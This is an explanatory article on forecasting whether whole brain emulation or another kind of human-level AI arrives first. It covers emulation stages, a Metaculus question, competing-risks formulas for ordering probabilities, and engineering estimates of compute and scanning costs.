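# Forecasting whether brain emulation or another kind of AI reaches human level first

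## The routes to human-level AI and the question of which comes first

Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a digital system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. People disagree about exactly where that threshold lies. There are two broad ways to build it. Brain emulation copies an existing human brain into software that behaves as that person would. In de novo AI, engineers design or train a system without copying a brain, as they do with today's language models. People have tried to forecast which will reach human level first using engineering models, surveys of experts and a crowd forecast that has run since 2016.

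### Brain emulation

The usual definition of brain emulation goes back to a 2007 workshop in Oxford. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the basic idea as scanning the structure of one particular brain in detail, then building a software model so faithful that it acts in essentially the same way as the original. It is also called whole brain emulation (WBE) or mind uploading, and the resulting digital person is called an "upload" or "em".

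Brain emulation has three stages: scanning, translation and simulation. To scan a brain, technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into pieces small enough for a microscope, and image every piece finely enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres, which can be 50 nanometres across or less. Scanning with present methods destroys the brain.

Translation turns the images into a model. Software corrects distortions, traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another), and estimates each cell's type and how it responds to its inputs. Researchers then add equations to the resulting database of parts to describe how each part changes over time. The database has to hold more than a connectome, which is a map of the neurons and their connections.

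In the simulation stage, a computer runs the model, which requires enough memory and processing power for about 86 billion neurons. The model also needs a simulated or robotic body, and surroundings for that body to act in, since the brain would otherwise have no input and no way to respond.

A dead brain's anatomy leaves much unknown about how its cells behaved in life. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) therefore treats recording activity in living brains as a separate core capability, alongside mapping structure and running the model. Researchers can use these recordings to help set the values that anatomy cannot supply and to check the finished model.

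Much of the appeal of whole brain emulation is that nobody has to understand intelligence to carry it out. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that low-level facts about the brain's parts, plus the rules by which they change, would be enough to reproduce intelligence. Bostrom later wrote that emulation "relies less on theoretical insight and more on technological capability", a line quoted in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016). According to the 2008 roadmap, researchers still need some theory to know which data matter. Emulation also depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that below some level of detail, the finer workings don't affect the behaviour of the whole. Nobody has yet confirmed this for the brain. Computers do have this property, so a programmer can emulate an old machine by reproducing its logic and ignoring the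 electric currents underneath. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains have no such level.

Much research simulates brain tissue without emulating a person. Zanichelli and colleagues define a simulation as matching a system's outputs by any means, and an emulation as matching them by reproducing the internal causes at a chosen level of biophysical detail. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

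An emulation can also reproduce how human brains work without copying a particular person's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a species-generic emulation, which behaves and learns as humans in general do, from an individual emulation, which keeps most of the memories and skills of the person scanned. Strictly, "brain emulation" means the individual kind, but published dates do not always refer to that kind. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum memo, argues that a timeline published by Max Schons, the project lead of the 2025 report, seems to end in a generic brain with fixed connection strengths, which could not learn. A forecaster would have to add some years to that timeline to get a date for the first emulation of a particular person.

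### AI that copies no brain

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, uses "de novo" for AI built from the ground up, with algorithms that programmers conceive. Today's leading systems fit this definition, although programmers wrote less of them by hand than "conceive" suggests. Developers choose the structure of an artificial neural network, and an automatic procedure then adjusts its internal numbers until the outputs fit a very large set of examples. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. OpenAI entered "N/A" on the form's line for any other kind of data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 similarly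 lists public material from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models.

These systems learn from what people have written and recorded, and nobody has copied the brains that produced it. Schons writes in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) that "in a sense, large language models are brain simulators", in that they reproduce some human behaviour, but with a different architecture from the brain's.

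Brain-inspired AI, which many sources call neuromorphic, borrows principles from the brain without copying any individual's brain. For example, a biological neuron builds up input until it crosses a threshold, fires a brief spike, and otherwise stays mostly idle, which saves energy. In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) converted an ordinary language model, Qwen3-4B, into one whose internal signals can run as sparse spikes on specialised chips. The converted model kept, on average, more than 95% of the original's performance on general benchmarks. It was made without a brain scan, so it is a de novo system with some features borrowed from the brain.

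The more an AI design borrows from the brain, the harder it is to distinguish from brain emulation. Eth places the simulation of a generic human brain somewhere between neuromorphic AI and brain emulation, while *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* describes neuromorphic AI as a partial brain emulation. In a forecast of which comes first, though, only a copy of a particular person counts as brain emulation, so if a brain-inspired system reached human level before anyone made such a copy, another kind of AI would have come first.

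Progress toward emulation is also easier to measure. Anyone can measure scanning resolution or simulation speed, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, whereas machine learning benchmarks leave it unclear how far a system has to go. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) argues that outsiders should be able to see emulation coming because it is a brute-force approach that needs massive investment in scanning and recording hardware, while a scientific insight could speed up other routes with little notice. A surprise is therefore more likely from de novo AI, which is one reason to be careful with predicted dates for the two routes.

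### The question of order

People ask which will come first because a copied person and a trained system would raise different problems. Some hope an emulation would be safer because it would inherit human motives and because people, having dealt with human minds all their lives, would find it easier to understand. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, sets out this case and the objections that humans can be selfish and cruel and that, if a more capable de novo AI followed, the world would have gone through two dangerous transitions. Eth still prefers emulation first, because fast-thinking uploads of able and ethical people could then work on making de novo AI safe. Emulation also raises an economic worry, because workers could be copied. Eth summarises the economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, in which renting an emulation costs less than paying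 a person, emulations multiply until they do almost all the work, and the market selects the most profitable minds for copying. The two routes also raise different questions about moral status. A copied person may have a living original. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines a man named Dave whose scan leaves him unharmed, so that BioDave and DigiDave both exist, and finds it natural that only BioDave should keep Dave's possessions and friends. With a trained system, which has no original, the question is whether it experiences anything at all. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, put such questions to 67 experts, who rated brain simulations the type most likely to be capable of experience in principle, and machine-learning systems the most likely to be the first that are. If they are right, society will first have to deal with the type whose capacity for experience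 is less certain.

Hanson's book is also part of the background to a public forecast on Metaculus, a website where people submit probabilities for future events and earn scores for accuracy. *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) opened on 6 November 2016 and closes on 1 January 2060. The question, whose full text is headed *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, is intended to track how the relative probabilities of "Ems" and other types of AI change over time.

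The question resolves as Yes if someone creates a viable emulated human before any other human-level digital intelligence exists. Viable means functioning, lasting and sane, and the emulation must be based on direct simulation of the connectome and as much other physical detail as necessary. The question resolves as No if another digital entity that can equal or surpass most or all core human cognitive capabilities comes first, though that criterion leaves room for dispute. If nobody has successfully demonstrated either by the start of 2060, the question resolves as ambiguous and forecasts are not scored.

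That last rule dates from 20 October 2018. Before then, the question would have resolved as No if human-level AI had not arrived by 2060. The change therefore altered the probability that a careful forecaster should enter.

### Cumulative probability, median and conditional probability

Forecasts about timing often give a cumulative probability, which is the chance that something has happened by a given year. Caviola and Saad asked experts when the first digital mind, meaning a computer system capable of subjective experience, would exist. The experts gave a 20% chance by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Cumulative probabilities never fall from one year to a later one, and the difference between two of them is the chance that the event happens between those years. Here that chance is about 20% for the decade after 2030 and about 15% for the whole second half of the century.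 The probabilities do not have to reach 100%, because the event may never happen.

The median date is the point at which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. Forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full* (2019) have put the median date for the first full emulation of a human brain at November 2073. This does not mean they expect it in or around 2073. Two forecasters could give the same median date even if one gave emulation a 30% chance before 2050 and the other gave it 3%. Surveys also use "median" to mean the middle answer when all responses are ranked by size, and the experts' percentages for digital minds are medians in this sense.

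A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another is true. Suppose a forecaster gives a 6% chance that brain emulation arrives first, before 2060, a 74% chance that some other human-level AI does, and a 20% chance that neither exists by then. Under Metaculus' original rule, the last 20% counted towards No, so the right forecast was 6%. Under the rule in force since 2018, that 20% is excluded, so the right forecast is 6 divided by the remaining 80, or 7.5%.

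The combined forecast on the 2016 question, which stood at 1.3% in October 2025, is the chance that brain emulation reaches human level first, given that some kind of AI does so before 2060. It is closely related to the ordering probability, meaning the chance that emulation arrives before any other human-level AI, with no deadline. Neither figure gives the chance that emulation will ever succeed. Someone could enter 1% on Metaculus and still be almost certain that people will one day copy a human brain, if they expect another kind of AI to reach human level sooner.

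## How to calculate the chance that one technology comes before another

The chance that one technology arrives before another depends on two uncertain dates, which a forecaster can combine using a method from medical statistics. A patient who has broken a hip may break it again or may die first, and death rules out a second fracture. Statisticians call such events competing risks, and they study which happens first and when. *Reflection on modern methods* (Llopis-Cardona, Armero and Sanfélix-Gimeno, 2021) applies the theory to 34,491 hip-fracture patients from the Valencia region of Spain. The same formulas work for two technologies, but the forecaster has to estimate the inputs by judgement because there is no large group of past cases.

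### The formula

Let E be the number of years until the first brain emulation, and R the number of years until the first human-level AI of any other kind. The probability that brain emulation comes first is P(E < R).

To calculate it, divide the future into very short intervals. Emulation comes first if it arrives during one of them and the rival is still missing at that point. This takes two ingredients:

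- f(t) is the probability density of emulation's arrival t years from now. Multiply it by a short length of time, dt, and the result is the chance that emulation arrives within that interval. A density of 0.01 per year means a chance of about 0.08% in any one month.
- S(t) is the rival's survival probability, which is the chance that the rival has still not arrived after t years. It starts at 1 and can only stay level or fall.

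If the two dates are independent, the chance that both things are true of a given interval is f(t) × S(t) × dt. The first emulation can arrive in only one interval, so the chances for all the intervals add up:

P(E < R) = ∫₀^∞ f(t) S(t) dt

The sign ∫ stands for this sum, from now (0) into the indefinite future (∞). A rough version needs only multiplication and addition. Suppose a forecaster gives emulation a 1% chance of arriving in the 2030s, 4% in the 2040s and 10% in the 2050s, and gives a 50%, 20% and 10% chance that the rival still hasn't arrived by the middle of each decade. Multiplying each pair gives 0.5 percentage points for the 2030s, 0.8 for the 2040s and 1.0 for the 2050s, so emulation has a 2.3% chance of arriving first, not counting later decades.

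The formula can also use hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet, so emulation's density equals its hazard rate, h(t), times the chance that emulation has not yet arrived. Write N(t) for the probability that neither technology has arrived by time t. The formula becomes:

P(E < R) = ∫₀^∞ h(t) N(t) dt

Llopis-Cardona and colleagues use this version. Adding up only to a chosen year gives the "cumulative incidence", the chance that emulation arrives first and does so by that year. As the chosen year gets later, the cumulative incidence rises and levels off at the ordering probability.

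### Why two median dates are not enough

The chance that emulation comes first depends on the whole spread of possible dates for both technologies, not just the medians, and especially on the chance of an unusually early emulation or an unusually late rival. For example, two forecasters might have the same median date for emulation, but one gives it a 30% chance of arriving before 2050 and the other gives it 3%. If the rival is certain to arrive at the start of 2050, those are also their probabilities that emulation comes first.

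The technology with the later median can still be more likely to arrive first. Suppose emulation has a 45% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 55% chance of arriving in 2060, while the rival has a 60% chance of arriving in 2040 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2070. Emulation's median is 2060 and the rival's is 2040. But emulation comes first if it arrives in 2030 (45%), or if it arrives in 2060 and the rival arrives in 2070 (55% × 40% = 22%). Its total chance of coming first is therefore 67%.

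Researchers often make a similar mistake when they treat the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test, a common statistical test, as a comparison of medians. *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* explains that the test's null hypothesis is, in general, that a random value from one group has a 50% chance of being below a random value from the other. The test can reject this hypothesis even when the groups have equal medians, because one group is more spread out. *Analyzing lognormal data* adds that the test compares medians only if one distribution is a shifted copy of the other. There is no reason to expect this of the distributions of arrival dates for emulation and its rival.

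A forecast may have no median arrival date. For example, someone might give emulation a 40% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 60% chance of never arriving. If the other kind of AI is due in 2040, the chance that emulation comes first is still 40%.

### Constant hazards

The simplest case has hazard rates that never change. Call emulation's hazard a and the rival's b. The rival's survival probability is then exp(−bt), where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets, and emulation's density is a × exp(−at). Sigman (2016), in *Review of the exponential distribution*, multiplies the two and integrates, which gives:

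P(E < R) = a / (a + b)

In Sigman's example, an office computer monitor fails at a rate of 0.25 a year and a home monitor at 0.5, so the chance that the office monitor fails first is 0.25/0.75, or one in three. As an illustration, if emulation had a hazard rate of 0.2% a year and the other kind of AI had one of 10%, the chance that emulation comes first would be 0.2/10.2, or about 2%.

The chance that emulation comes first depends only on the ratio of the two hazards. A forecaster who set both ten times too high would get the dates badly wrong but still calculate this chance correctly. Doubling emulation's hazard alone, to 0.4%, nearly doubles the chance, to 3.8%.

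Sigman also proves that with constant hazards, the time of the first arrival is independent of which technology arrives first. The average wait for the first of the two is 1/0.102, or 9.8 years. The average is the same in futures where emulation comes first, even though emulation alone would take 500 years on average, because a slow technology comes before a fast one mainly when it arrives unusually early.

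A forecaster who looks at emulation alone will overstate its chance of arriving first. With a hazard of 0.2% a year and no competition, emulation has a 9.5% chance of arriving within 50 years, but its chance of arriving in that time and before the rival is just under 2%. *Competing-Risk Cure Models* (2026) describes the same error in medicine, where analysts overestimate how often an event occurs if they treat patients who died of something else as though they had left the study. The 9.5% figure applies to the equivalent of what *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions* calls a "hypothetical world", in which nothing else can happen to the patient.

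When hazards are constant, the ordering probability stays the same for as long as neither technology exists. After 14 years with neither, it is still 2%, because the hazards are the same as they were at the start. Sigman calls this the memoryless property. It describes emulation poorly, because emulation depends on scanners and brain models that engineers have yet to build.

### A period when emulation is impossible

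Suppose instead that emulation cannot happen for 14 years and has a hazard of 1% a year after that, while the rival's hazard is 10% a year throughout. The chance that the rival does not arrive in the first 14 years is exp(−1.4), or 24.7%. After that, both hazards are constant, so if neither has arrived, emulation's chance of coming first is 1/(1 + 10), or 9.1%. The overall chance that emulation comes first is therefore 24.7% × 9.1%, or about 2.2%.

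After seven years without a rival, the forecast should be 4.5%. After 14 years, it should be 9.1%, four times the original figure. It rises even with no new knowledge about brains and no change in assumptions, because we can rule out the futures in which the rival arrived earlier.

A rising forecast does not by itself show that emulation research is going well. A forecaster who expects to give 9.1% in year 14 if no rival has arrived should still give 2.2% today. There is a 24.7% chance of reaching year 14 without a rival, and a 75.3% chance that the rival arrives by then and the forecast falls to zero. The average of the two forecasts, weighted by these probabilities, is 2.2%.

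Waiting can also lower the forecast. The direction depends on emulation's current share of the total hazard, which is its own hazard divided by the sum of the two. If the ordering probability is higher than that share, emulation has a better chance in later years, so each year in which neither technology arrives raises the forecast. If it is lower, each such year lowers the forecast. During the 14 years when emulation is impossible, its share is zero, so the forecast can only rise. Now suppose that emulation has a constant hazard of 0.2%, and that the rival has one of 5% for ten years and 20% afterwards. The ordering probability is 2.1% today but 1.0% at year 10 if neither has arrived, because the rival's hazard is higher from then on.

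This calculation assumes that emulation will eventually be possible. A forecaster may doubt that, for example because the brain's finer workings might matter at every level of detail. With a 30% chance that emulation can never work, the densities add up to 70%, and the figures of 2.2% and 9.1% become 1.6% and 6.4%. Medical statisticians use "cure models" when some patients may never suffer the event. *Competing-Risk Cure Models* cautions that a flat survival curve cannot by itself establish a cure. Similarly, a long stretch without an emulation could mean that emulation is impossible or only that it is slow to develop.

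### Uncertainty about the rival's speed

The examples so far assume that the forecaster knows the rival's hazard, which nobody does in practice. In the next example, emulation is still impossible for 14 years and has a 1% hazard afterwards, but the rival's hazard is equally likely to be 20% or 2% a year.

If the rival is fast, it has a 6.1% chance of not arriving within 14 years. Emulation then has a 1-in-21 chance of arriving first, for an overall chance of 0.3%. If the rival is slow, those chances are 75.6% and 1 in 3, for an overall chance of 25.2%. The average of the two overall chances is 12.7%, and nearly all of it comes from the slow case.

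Applying the formula once, with the average hazard of 11%, gives emulation a 1.8% chance of coming first. That is about a seventh of the right answer, because averaging the hazards first obscures the possibility that accounts for most of emulation's chance.

Fourteen years without a rival is evidence that the rival is slow. The chance of a rival not arriving in that time was 75.6% if it was slow and 6.1% if it was fast, so the probability that the rival is slow has gone from 50% to 92.6%. The ordering probability has risen to 31%. If the forecaster had ignored this evidence and still thought the two speeds equally likely, it would have risen only to 19%.

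In *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026) show the same mechanism in an imaginary drug trial. Half the patients carry an undiscovered genetic risk factor. Among untreated patients, carriers have a constant hazard of death of 0.5 and the others 0.1, so the group's average hazard starts at 0.3. By time 5 only 12% of the survivors are carriers, so the average has fallen to about 0.15, even though no patient's own hazard has changed. The same happens when a forecaster averages over possible worlds instead of patients. As years pass without a rival, worlds where it was likely to arrive early make up a smaller share of those that remain, and the rival's average hazard falls from 11% to 3.3%.

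A forecaster's initial uncertainty about the rival technology's speed determines how much they can learn from the years in which it fails to arrive. Someone certain that it had a 10% chance of arriving each year would learn nothing about its speed from 14 years without it and would have to attribute the wait to bad luck, but few people should be that certain.

### When both dates depend on the same causes

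Multiplying f(t) by S(t) assumes that knowing emulation's date would tell a forecaster nothing about the rival's. That fails if the two have causes in common, such as the price of computing. The rival's ordinary survival probability then has to give way to a conditional one:

P(E < R) = ∫₀^∞ f(t) P(R > t | E = t) dt

The new term is the chance that the rival has not arrived by time t, given that emulation arrives at t. Statisticians often describe the dependence between the two arrival dates with a copula, a function that joins two separate distributions into a joint one. A forecaster can usually avoid using one by listing a few scenarios for the shared cause, calculating the chance that emulation comes first in each as though the dates were independent, and averaging the results, weighted by each scenario's probability.

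For example, the rival's hazard could still be 20% or 2%, and emulation's hazard after year 14 could be 1.8% or 0.2%, again with equal chances. If the two hazards are independent, the ordering probability is 10.8%. If a shared cause makes both high or both low, it falls to 3.7%. If whatever speeds up one technology slows down the other, perhaps because they compete for the same money, it rises to 17.9%. The forecast for each technology's arrival date is the same in all three cases, so good published timelines for both could be consistent with very different ordering probabilities.

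In this example, a shared cause lowers the chance that emulation comes first. Emulation is the slower technology, so it comes first mostly when the other kind of AI is delayed, and that delay doesn't help if the same cause also delays emulation. Correlation does not always have this effect. If two events have identical separate distributions and the dependence between them is symmetric, each has a 50% chance of coming first, however strong the dependence is. This follows from formulas in *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models* (Schwarz, Jongbloed and Van Keilegom, 2013).

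Even if there were data, they might not reveal the correlation, because an observer sees only the first event and never learns when the other would have happened. *HACSurv* (2024) describes a 1975 result by the statistician Anastasios Tsiatis, who showed that for any set of observations produced by dependent risks, some model with independent risks could have produced the same ones. Schwarz and colleagues report that Crowder showed in 1991 that the problem remains even when researchers know both separate distributions.

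For forecasting, the hazard version of the formula largely avoids this difficulty. It uses emulation's hazard *given that neither technology has arrived*, so the forecaster can ask, "If it is 2045 and there is still no human-level AI of any kind, what is the chance of an emulation this year?" A forecaster who answers honestly will already have accounted for whatever has held the rival back. Llopis-Cardona and colleagues choose hazards over unseen arrival times for a similar reason.

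Asking the question this way also correctly leaves out everything after the first arrival, because none of it can change the order. Suppose that human-level AI would work out how to emulate a brain within five years. That might make emulation's median date decades earlier, but it would not change the probability that emulation comes first. The crowd's median date for a first full emulation comes from a question about when emulation happens at all, with or without help from AI. If a forecaster took a probability density from such a timeline and multiplied it by the probability that the rival had not yet arrived, as though the two dates were independent, the result would count as wins some emulations that only a rival AI could have produced.

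A model that stops at the first event is enough to estimate which technology comes first. A forecaster who also wants to know whether emulation will *ever* arrive needs another hazard rate, for emulation in a world that already has human-level AI. In the hip-fracture study, Llopis-Cardona and colleagues compared a simple model, which ends a patient's record at the first event, with a fuller one. In the fuller model, a patient can break a hip again and die later, just as an emulation could follow another kind of AI. The two models gave almost identical estimates for the competing events, and the fuller one also gave the risk of death after a second fracture.

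### What a cutoff date does

Real forecasting questions need an end date. The Metaculus question on which technology arrives first becomes void if neither exists by 2060. Similarly, *Betting on conditionals* discusses bets that the parties call off if a condition fails, and notes that whether such a bet was good depends on the conditional probability.

A void question earns nothing on Metaculus whatever number the forecaster enters, so the chance of that outcome cannot affect which number is best. With a cutoff c years away, the right forecast is therefore the chance that emulation arrives first before the cutoff, divided by the chance that anything arrives before the cutoff:

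P(E < R, given an arrival before c) = ∫₀^c f(t) S(t) dt ÷ (1 − N(c))

This formula assumes independence, and N(c) is again the probability that neither technology has arrived. With constant hazards a and b, the cutoff makes no difference. *Target Trial Emulation Using Hospital-Based Observational Data* gives the chance that the event with hazard a comes first within t years as a/(a + b) multiplied by 1 − exp(−(a + b)t). The second factor is the chance that at least one event has happened by then, so dividing by that chance leaves a/(a + b).

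The start of 2060 is about 33 years away. Here is how the three worked cases come out under different rules, counting the 14 years from now:

| Assumptions | No deadline | Neither by 2060 counts as No | Neither by 2060 voids the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation 0.2% a year, rival 10% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Emulation impossible for 14 years, then 1%; rival 10% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Emulation impossible for 14 years, then 1%; rival equally likely to be 20% or 2% | 12.7% | 5.6% | 7.1% |

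The rule barely matters in the first two rows, because the rival almost certainly arrives by 2060. In the last row, there is a 21% chance that neither technology arrives by then, nearly always because the rival is slow. Emulation is most likely to come first in those cases, but the rule excludes them by voiding the question. A forecaster could therefore consistently give emulation a 7% chance of coming first under this rule and a 13% chance with no deadline.

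Waiting still affects the forecast when there is a cutoff. In the last row, someone who reaches year 14 without a rival appearing should raise the forecast on the voidable question from 7.1% to about 29%, close to the 31% that applies without a cutoff. If the cutoff fell before year 14, the forecast should be zero from the start, even for someone confident that emulation will eventually work.

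## Engineering estimates of when brain emulation becomes possible

To predict which technology will come first, a forecaster has to estimate the probability that emulation arrives in each future year. There are no past cases to use, so engineers split the job into parts, estimate when each will be ready, and use the latest date as their estimate for emulation.

### Computing power at each level of detail

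Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which software might model a brain, from broad functional modules at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11. The forecasts mostly turn on four of them:

- Level 4 treats each neuron as a simple unit that fires when its input is strong enough, and keeps track of the state of each synapse.
- Level 5 divides every neuron into compartments and follows the voltages, currents and ion channels in each.
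- Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules.
- Level 7 adds proteins and the activity of genes.

Nobody knows which level of detail is enough. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, the consensus was somewhere in levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought the first emulations might need elements of levels 8 or 9. The first emulation may well need more detail than later ones, because its makers will not yet know what they can leave out.

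Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how many calculations per second emulating a human brain would take at each level. At level 5, for example, they assumed 10¹⁵ compartments, 1,000 calculations per compartment at each update, and 10,000 updates a second, for a total of 10²² calculations per second. They then projected the price of computing forward to estimate when a project could afford this. Their slow trend follows ordinary computers, whose processing per dollar grew tenfold every 6.4 years, and their fast trend follows supercomputers, for which the same growth took 3.7 years.

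| Level | Calculations per second | $1 million budget, slow trend | $1 million budget, fast trend | $1 billion budget, slow trend | $1 billion budget, fast trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 | 2023 | 2008 |
| 5 | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 | 2049 | 2022 |
| 6 | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 | 2068 | 2033 |
| 7 | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 | 2074 | 2037 |

The fast trend was too optimistic from the start. It implies that $1 billion would have bought 10¹⁸ calculations per second in 2008, but Roadrunner, the record-holding supercomputer of that year, managed 1.7 × 10¹⁵ for over $100 million. Ten Roadrunners would have cost over $1 billion and provided about a sixtieth of the predicted speed. The slow trend has been much more accurate. It implies that $1 billion would buy 10¹⁸ calculations per second in 2023, and the Frontier supercomputer passed that speed in 2022 at a cost of about $600 million.

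Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century. This is a claim about hardware, because the table gives the earliest year a project could buy enough processing power, whether or not anyone has a scanned brain to run on it.

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain are now memory capacity and the speed at which chips exchange data. The roadmap had treated memory as an easier requirement than processing power, estimating that $1 million would buy enough storage for level 5 by 2019. In 2024 a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that also run most AI). The simulation ran 120 times slower than a real brain, mainly because of delays in moving data between chips. A forecast based on processing power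 alone will therefore give hardware dates that are somewhat too early.

### Sandberg's model of arrival dates

Six years after the roadmap, Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, combined hardware with the other requirements. A Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain quantity at random, works out the result, and repeats this many times to build up a spread of outcomes. Each run of Sandberg's model goes as follows:

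1. Draw the level of detail that emulation needs. The draws centre on level 5, in line with the workshop's view, and mostly stay within about a level of it. This sets the computing power required.
2. Draw the amount that a project can spend on computing, between $1 million and $1 billion. A budget of $1–10 million is as likely as one of $100 million to $1 billion.
3. Draw a future for the price of computing. The model takes a random sample of the historical data and fits an S-shaped curve to it, so that progress is fast for a while and then levels off.
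4. Find the year in which the budget first buys enough computing power. In some runs the curve levels off too soon and that year never comes.
5. Draw the year in which industrial-scale research on scanning brains and interpreting the scans begins, at some point within 30 years of 2014.
6. Add a delay for scanning to succeed, typically about ten years but with a wide spread.
7. Add a separate delay, from the same starting year, for neuroscientists to learn how to turn a scan into a working model. Sandberg found this the hardest part to estimate and gave it a standard deviation of 30 years.

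Emulation becomes possible only when hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready, so it is unlikely to arrive early even if each has a fair chance of being early. If three independent requirements each had a 50% chance of being met by 2050, the chance of all three being met by then would be one in eight. In the model, hardware is independent of the other two, but scanning and neuroscience are not independent of each other, because both depend on when the same research programme starts.

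Sandberg ran 100,000 of these scenarios. Among those in which emulation arrives, a quarter have it by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. Only 2.4% have it before 2040. Hardware is the last requirement to be met in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

All those dates assume that computers eventually become good enough, which didn't happen in 20% of runs. The overall chance of emulation by 2064 is therefore 50% of 80%, or 40%. The chance is 20% by 2053 and 60% by 2080, and emulation becomes more likely than not around 2070. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* omits this condition when it reports a chance of about 50% by 2064, a figure it credits to the 2008 roadmap.

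Even 40% is high, because the model assumes that neuroscientists will eventually work out how to interpret a scan. Sandberg says nobody can estimate the chance that this is impossible, for example because brains do something no computer can reproduce. Each forecaster therefore has to supply a figure for that chance. Someone who put it at 30% would lower the 40% to 28%.

In the model, how much warning people would get also depends on which obstacle is overcome last. If it is hardware, researchers would already be emulating small animals while they waited for bigger computers, so outsiders would see emulation coming. If it is neuroscience, Sandberg notes that the breakthrough could come suddenly, after years of little apparent progress. By then, computing might be cheap enough to run a great many emulations from the start. This weakens the argument that outsiders would have warning, since in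 a third of cases they might not.

### How much depends on the computing trend

The main results use data on computing prices that Koh and Magee published in 2006. Earlier versions of the paper used a 2001 dataset from the economist William Nordhaus, and Sandberg gives those results in an appendix. In a second appendix, he replaces the S-curve with steady exponential growth.

| Computing trend | A quarter of successes by | Half by | Three quarters by | Runs that never succeed |
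|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, 2006 data | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% |
| S-curve, 2001 data | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% |
| Steady exponential growth | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | 0% |

With the older data, emulation fails in 51% of runs, so there is no year by which it is more likely than not. Among the runs that succeed, the median date is 2059, against 2064 with the newer data. The overall chance of emulation by 2059 is therefore under 25%. The median is earlier because, when computing levels off early, the runs that need a lot of it fail, leaving those in which emulation is easy and so comes soon.

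The pattern reverses for the years before 2040. The older data give emulation a 10% chance of arriving by then among successful runs, or about 4.9% overall, while the newer data give 1.9%. The older data therefore give emulation a better chance of beating a fast-moving rival, even though they make its eventual success less likely.

Fitting past computing prices with a single exponential instead of an S-curve moves the median date for emulation from 2064 to 2115, even though an exponential has no ceiling. The exponential has to fit the whole history of computing, so it follows the slower long-run pace and misses the speed-up after 2000 that the S-curves capture. Sandberg writes that the alternative fits "do not change the conclusions drastically". That is true of the two S-curves' dates, but hardly of the exponential's.

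The ceiling is questionable. Sandberg concedes that a rich enough civilisation might pay for vast amounts of computing whatever the physical limits, and the 20% failure rate depends on this never happening. It also depends on the budget limit staying at $1 billion however much the world economy grows. The largest technology companies already spend far more than that on data centres. A higher limit would bring the hardware date forward and make some of the failed runs succeed.

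Other developments since 2014 point to later dates. Twelve years of the 30-year window for starting industrial-scale research have passed, and Schons still describes a "brain fab", a facility that would scan and model brains on that scale, as an idea. If that research has not started yet, this rules out most of the runs that reached emulation earliest, and the 2.4% for arrival before 2040 is too high on the model's own assumptions. The model also leaves out the cost of electricity, although in some of its scenarios a single emulation uses more electricity than the world now generates.

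### What a human scan would cost

Sandberg's model limits a project's spending on computing but leaves out the cost of scanning. This helps explain why scanning is rarely the last obstacle in the model's results, although recent estimates suggest it would be one of the largest expenses.

*Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) starts from a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, on mapping a mouse's connectome. The report estimated that the imaging would take 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years and cost $200–300 million. Having people correct the software's mistakes in tracing neurons from slice to slice would cost another $7–21 billion.

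A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's, so imaging it at the same rate would take about 240,000 microscope-years, or 24,000 electron microscopes running for a decade.

Expansion microscopy may be cheaper. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells to about twenty times its original width, so that light microscopes can show synapses. Antibodies can also mark particular proteins, which electron microscopes show poorly. But LICONN, a version detailed enough for tracing densely packed neurons, took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that speed, imaging a human brain would still take about 900,000 microscope-years.

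Some light microscopes already collect data about 56 times as fast as LICONN, but their resolution is too coarse. If engineers could combine that speed with LICONN's detail, the total would fall from 900,000 microscope-years to about 16,000. At roughly $200,000 each, the microscopes for a one-year scan would then cost about $3 billion. That figure is a target, because nobody has built a microscope with both the speed and the detail.

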